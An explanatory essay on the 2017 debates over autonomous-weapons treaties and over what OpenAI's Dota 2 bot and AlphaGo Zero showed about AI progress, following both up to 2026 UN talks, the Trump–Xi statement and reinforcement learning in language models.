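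A treaty could still be useful if one great power broke it, though the sceptics tend to count that as failure. The founders were also worried about terrorists and despots, who mostly buy or steal what others mass-produce. If the largest arms makers built fewer autonomous weapons and didn't export them, fewer would reach terrorists and despots, even if Russia cheated from the first day. A limit would do less to stop crude weapons, again because the parts are cheap and a determined group can assemble one from a hobby drone, but it would still slow the spread of good ones.

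### How much of a race Putin's remark revealed

There are good reasons to read Putin's remark as part of a speech to students. He was encouraging children to take up science, AI was one of several subjects, and he announced nothing about weapons or money. He also warned against monopolies and offered to share the technology, which a leader who expected to win a race for world domination would have little reason to do.

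On the other hand, Putin commanded a nuclear arsenal, and he was talking about drones deciding wars. Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed* reports that later that month someone assured him that excavators dig better than a person with a shovel, yet don't eat us. He objected that "they don't think". He seems to have been interested in the subject and somewhat uneasy about it.

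The remark also had effects that didn't depend on what he meant. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credited him with moving AI from laboratories and the Pentagon's basement "to the forefront of international politics". Officials elsewhere could quote him when they asked for money. But the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, published in July 2017, was better evidence of a race, and Musk's tweet named China before Russia.

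Hacker News users' views of Russia's chances are unknown. The blogger at Afflictor thought that Russia was falling behind by many measures and that the future did not belong to Putin, but he was judging the country as a whole rather than its AI. GZERO Media later described Russia as lagging in AI and cited a count of significant machine-learning systems that gave the United States 16, Britain eight and China three. By then Putin was complaining that foreign domination of AI was "unacceptable and dangerous". His 2017 warning against monopoly makes most sense if Russia expected another country to have one.

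Russia still matters to the argument about weapons. A country that is far behind in large language models can block a treaty, and it can build a drone that recognises a tank, because that takes a much smaller program.

### The talks and the wars since

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, countries at a week-long conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit themselves to binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them. Three days before the conference ended, the Red Cross urged governments, in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act now to preserve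 human control over the use of force.

The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the failure to Russia, while *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributed it to opposition from the United States as well. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the founders' letter, complained that countries had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

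The sceptics of 2017 were right that a treaty would be very hard to get. Their prediction that countries would cheat on one remains untested because no treaty has been agreed. The powers with the most to gain from the weapons could avoid limits by refusing to agree to them.

Autonomous weapons have arrived, though more slowly than the founders feared. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone. In November 2026, according to ABC News, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances in conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, says that "AI-powered" weapons are in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but that is a much looser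 description. In Ukraine, a pilot often chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, in case jamming cuts the link. A person has still decided on that attack, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, though letting the software choose the target would be a small further step. Jamming has pushed both armies towards autonomy, as the argument about military advantage would predict.

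### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China came closer to a common position that same week, at least in words. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. If that holds, it is evidence against the view that rivals can never restrain themselves.

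Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

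Bessent's wording also shifted as he spoke. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, while the last would allow a general to order an attack and let drones choose whom to kill.

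## What the Dota 2 bot and AlphaGo Zero showed

The arguments about regulators and treaties were mostly about hypothetical machines, but OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero already worked in 2017. Both had surpassed the best human players mainly through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. People disagreed about how much a win at a game shows about progress towards AGI.

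No copy of the August or October comments turned up either, so the views below come from blog posts of the time, from Reddit, and from Hacker News comments about OpenAI's later Dota systems.

### A duel with one hero

In a full game of Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and each player picks a hero from more than a hundred. OpenAI's bot played a much smaller one-on-one version that some tournaments also use, and in its matches both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend. The first player to kill the other twice or destroy a tower wins. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down a lane, and a player earns gold by landing the final blow on one, called a "last hit".

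OpenAI fed the bot data from the game's programming interface, such as the positions of heroes and creeps, instead of images of the screen. The bot sent back commands about as often as a person would. It received rewards for winning and for measures such as health and last hits. The extra rewards help because the result of a game gives little information about which of the bot's many hundreds of actions were good.

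OpenAI's timeline uses the game's own skill ratings. About 58% of players are below 3,000, and 99.99% are below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 March | First learning results, in a simple exercise |
| 8 May | A tester rated 1,500 says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | The bot beats that tester |
| 30 June | It wins most games against a tester rated 3,000 |
| 8 July | It barely wins its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500 |
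| 7 August | It beats three current or former professionals, losing one game of nine |
| 9 August | It beats Arteezy, a top player rated 10,000, by 10–0 |
| 10 August | It beats SumaiL, the top one-against-one player, by 6–0 |
| 11 August | It beats Dendi, a former world champion, by 2–0 |

The bot's rapid improvement stands out. In under five weeks, it went from narrowly beating a semi-professional to beating everyone. Its win over Dendi on the main stage was not the most impressive of the week, since his rating was 7,300.

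On the night of the match, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had "learned the game from scratch by self-play". One of its researchers, quoted in *OpenAI Bot Remains Undefeated against World's Greatest Dota 2 Players*, said they hadn't hard-coded any strategy. Five days later OpenAI described more human help than these statements suggested. Its staff had listed a few dozen sets of items the bot could buy, and had trained its opening manoeuvre separately. When a professional called Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, they added that purchase to the list.

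Self-play produced tactics that nobody had planned. Two days before the Dendi match, the newest version kept losing health in the opening wave, and the staff considered going back to an older one. Then they noticed that it was luring copies of itself into attacking. More self-play fixed the problem, because the copies learned to counter the trick, but it took more time than the staff had. They instead combined the two versions, using Monday's for the opening, and finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

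Players at the tournament soon beat the bot, which SumaiL had called unbeatable. OpenAI let them try anything, and in more than 1,000 games they found three methods that worked. Some players got the creeps to chase them around the map, dozens at a time, until the bot's undefended tower fell. Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and used the lead to kill it again. A few very skilled players landed several of Shadow Fiend's opening attacks in quick succession. The creep trick is the most revealing, because a beginner could do it and a person would work out a response within a game or two. The bot learned only during training, so it couldn't work out a response while playing.

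### Known methods on a narrow task

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher at Google, published *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* before OpenAI had given any details. He correctly guessed that the bot could only play Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend, read the game through the programming interface, got partial rewards along the way, and learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm Hacker News had mostly ignored in July. He suspected there weren't many breakthroughs behind the bot, "just some grunt work".

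Irpan also thought the interface gave the bot an advantage. Human players can see every health bar too, but they can't track all of them to the exact hit point. He was less worried about the bot's click speed, because a Dota player controls only one character.

He thought it barely possible for a bot to learn with wins and losses as its only rewards, and wrote that one that did would be "insane". In a 2018 summary on Reddit, gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, noted that the duel bot had trained reasonably well that way. The bot therefore depended less on human hints than the sceptics had assumed.

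Denny Britz, who writes the machine-learning blog WildML, came to a similar view. His post "Hype or Not?", which links to its own Hacker News thread, led Data Science Weekly's *Issue 195* (2017). The news had shocked him, and he wondered whether he had missed a recent breakthrough. After looking into how the bot worked, he decided it was an impressive achievement but not the breakthrough the press described. His year-end WildML review, *AI and Deep Learning in 2017* (2017), called AlphaGo probably the biggest success story of the year and the Dota duel an "initial success".

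People who were more impressed could accept all of these facts. If known methods and a lot of computing were enough to build the bot, further progress would depend on money and engineering, which are much easier to supply than brilliant new ideas. Szymon Sidor, one of the bot's engineers, came close to saying this on Y Combinator's podcast that November. He complained that researchers kept adding features to their models to deal with hard problems, while very few tried to find out what the existing methods could do.

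Musk, OpenAI's co-chairman, used the match to warn about AI, tweeting that Dota was vastly more complex than chess and Go and that AI posed far more risk than North Korea. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* accepted his boast about the result "only to a point", because the conditions favoured the bot. The full game is probably more complex than Go, but the bot couldn't play it. The better evidence for his worry was how quickly people went from finding the bot beatable to losing every game to it.

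### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero used much less human help. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) lists what the program started with: the rules, a way of scoring finished games, the board's grid shape and its symmetries. The program began by playing at random.

It has one neural network, which takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

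Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average estimate of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the network's original probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and c is a constant. The total covers all moves from that position. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but their bonus shrinks with each visit, and if a move keeps leading to bad positions, the search chooses other moves instead.

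Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B only 10%, but the search finds that B leads somewhere better and spends 1,200 simulations on B and 300 on A. The search's probabilities are then 75% for B and about 19% for A. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its own probabilities closer to the search's and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. In symbols, it reduces

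(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that discourages extreme weights. Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v the estimate, π the search's probabilities and p the network's. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves still, and the loop repeats.

Self-play worked more smoothly than many people expected. A system that learns only to beat its latest version can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back, beating its previous version each time without ever getting better. In a Reddit session with DeepMind's researchers, gwern asked why this hadn't happened. Silver credited the search, which makes each new set of moves much stronger before the network learns from them. Thomas Anthony, who had independently developed nearly the same algorithm, added that a search tends to find the fix for a weakness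 before the network can learn to exploit it.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and hand-made features.

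Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games alone. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of starting training, because copying people had limited how well it could play.

Much of the press coverage mentioned that AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but that was the number it used to play a match. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017), on the blog Modern Descartes, calculated that DeepMind needed about 2,000 to generate the training games in three days. Five million games of about 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, would take one chip 500 million seconds, or nearly sixteen years. A user in the Reddit session pointed out that hobbyists could easily write the program but could not train it as DeepMind had.

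### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had been arguing since 2008 about whether AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months, which is called a fast takeoff. Hanson thought broad ability depends on a huge stock of knowledge and specialised parts, which many companies would build up gradually and sell to one another. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could make much of that stock unnecessary.

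Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind threw away all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and the program got better. Its design was also simpler than its predecessors', with no sign of a market in specialised Go components. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind lost interest in playing people. None of this had required an AI that improves itself, which his original argument had relied on mainly.

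He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world, where a program can learn everything by playing. He answered that people had the same closed world and still took centuries to learn the game. If people now expected the real world's messy facts to keep AI slow, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was false.

Hanson answered that one simple tool is weak evidence about broad systems. An economy needs thousands of different abilities, and it would be surprising if none of them had a simple solution, so Go could just be one of the easy ones. That is a good reply to the claim that AlphaGo Zero shows how general AI will develop, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point, because before 2016 many experts had considered Go one of the hard ones.

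The technical details partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Silver and colleagues found that switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 means winning three games in four. Merging two older networks into one added about 600 more. Design therefore mattered a great deal, as Yudkowsky said, but one of the two big gains came from an idea that other researchers had published for a different purpose, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Anthony's near-identical algorithm also suggests that DeepMind's lead in ideas was small. Its lead in chips was larger but didn't last, since Facebook had used the published method to build its own superhuman Go program by May 2018.

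### Five heroes

Irpan wrote in 2017 that current approaches couldn't solve the full game of Dota and that it would take new ideas. The Modern Descartes post predicted that extending AlphaGo Zero's success to games in continuous time would take another breakthrough on the scale of tree search.

OpenAI tested these predictions within a year. In June 2018 it announced OpenAI Five, a team of five networks that had begun to beat amateur teams. The system played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day, on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, and learned with a scaled-up version of the duel bot's algorithm. The researchers said they too had expected such long games to need something fundamentally new. gwern listed things the system did without, including tree search, imitation of human players and nearly all communication between the five agents.

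An OpenAI researcher on Hacker News compared the result to the history of deep learning, in which "existing algorithms at large scale solve otherwise unsolvable problems". The researcher said that anyone with a very hard problem and a simulator for it now had a practical way forward, though this still had to be shown in the real world. Another OpenAI researcher, posting as ilyasut, corrected a comment there about why training was feasible. According to a Reddit reader's summary of the correction, the noise in the learning signal grows exponentially with the difficulty of exploring the game, but self-play and intermediate rewards had kept it under control. That gives the sceptics some support, since these methods are easier to arrange in a game than outside one.

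Irpan (2018) wrote that the news had come slightly earlier than he expected, and repeated that the bots' view of the game was far beyond any human's. gwern found the result troubling for safety because large gains had again come in little time, and despite serious bugs, including one that heavily penalized the system for reaching level 25. A developer can't assume that a system that performs well is working as intended.

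OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at the August 2018 championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the winner of that championship, 2–0. Irpan (2019) noted that OG was by then ranked about eleventh in the world but didn't think this mattered, because a system that has reached semi-professional level mostly just needs more training to go the rest of the way. The duel bot had followed the same pattern in the summer of 2017.

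OpenAI then let the public play. According to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*, more than 15,000 people took part over four days, and the bots won 99.4% of 7,215 games. Hacker News users argued about what the roughly 43 losses meant in a thread on OpenAI's December 2019 paper about the system. One user said that the bots had a single strategy, moving as a group and forcing fights, and that a few strong players had worked it out and then won more than half of their games. Another objected that OG had played with 17 heroes out of about 115. A third calculated that the bots reacted in 170 to 270 milliseconds, while people need about 400 when they must first decide whether to act. But another user thought that people were too quick to focus on what OpenAI had left out, and listed what the bots had learned within those limits, such as when to retreat and how to divide resources among five players.

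Players who led creeps around the map in 2017 exploited the Dota 2 bot's weakness to unfamiliar play, and years of stronger self-play did not remove this kind of weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that had learned by a method descended from AlphaGo Zero's. He slowly surrounded a group of stones, a tactic that another program had found and that a decent human player would have noticed.

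### From games to general-purpose models

These methods need a simulator, and nobody has one that can score a legal argument or a business plan, so the methods were used mostly in games for several years. There were exceptions, such as the robotic arm that OpenAI told The Outline it had trained with its Dota algorithms, but that training also took place largely in simulation.

Language models supplied much of what was missing. Developers first train a network to predict enormous amounts of human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. For ChatGPT, the rewards came from people's judgements. For the reasoning models that followed, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many of the rewards came from programs that checked the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest example, R1-Zero, in January 2025. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and coding problems without worked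 solutions and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. By 2026 reinforcement learning was a standard part of training the strongest general-purpose models, including those that write software and operate computers.

Britz and Irpan were right that the bot's task was narrow, its methods were known and its interface helped it. But Irpan was wrong about what further progress would require. The known methods went much further than he expected, first in the full game of Dota and then, when applied to language models, in subjects unrelated to games.

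Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter. R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but it started from a network trained on trillions of human-written words, and nobody has produced a comparable general model by self-play from nothing. He was less right about specialised parts, because the same basic design now handles law, chemistry and programming. Yudkowsky listed conditions for AI progress to stay slow, and one was that machines couldn't quickly absorb the knowledge people had built up over centuries, but language models absorb a great deal of it in a few months of training.

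The general models have still taken years to make the kind of progress that AlphaGo Zero made in days, and several companies have stayed within months of one another in what their models can do. Yudkowsky's original argument was about AI that improves AI, and the games of 2017 couldn't test it, because getting better at Go doesn't make a program better at designing Go programs. Developers have only recently begun to give their models a substantial share of AI research.
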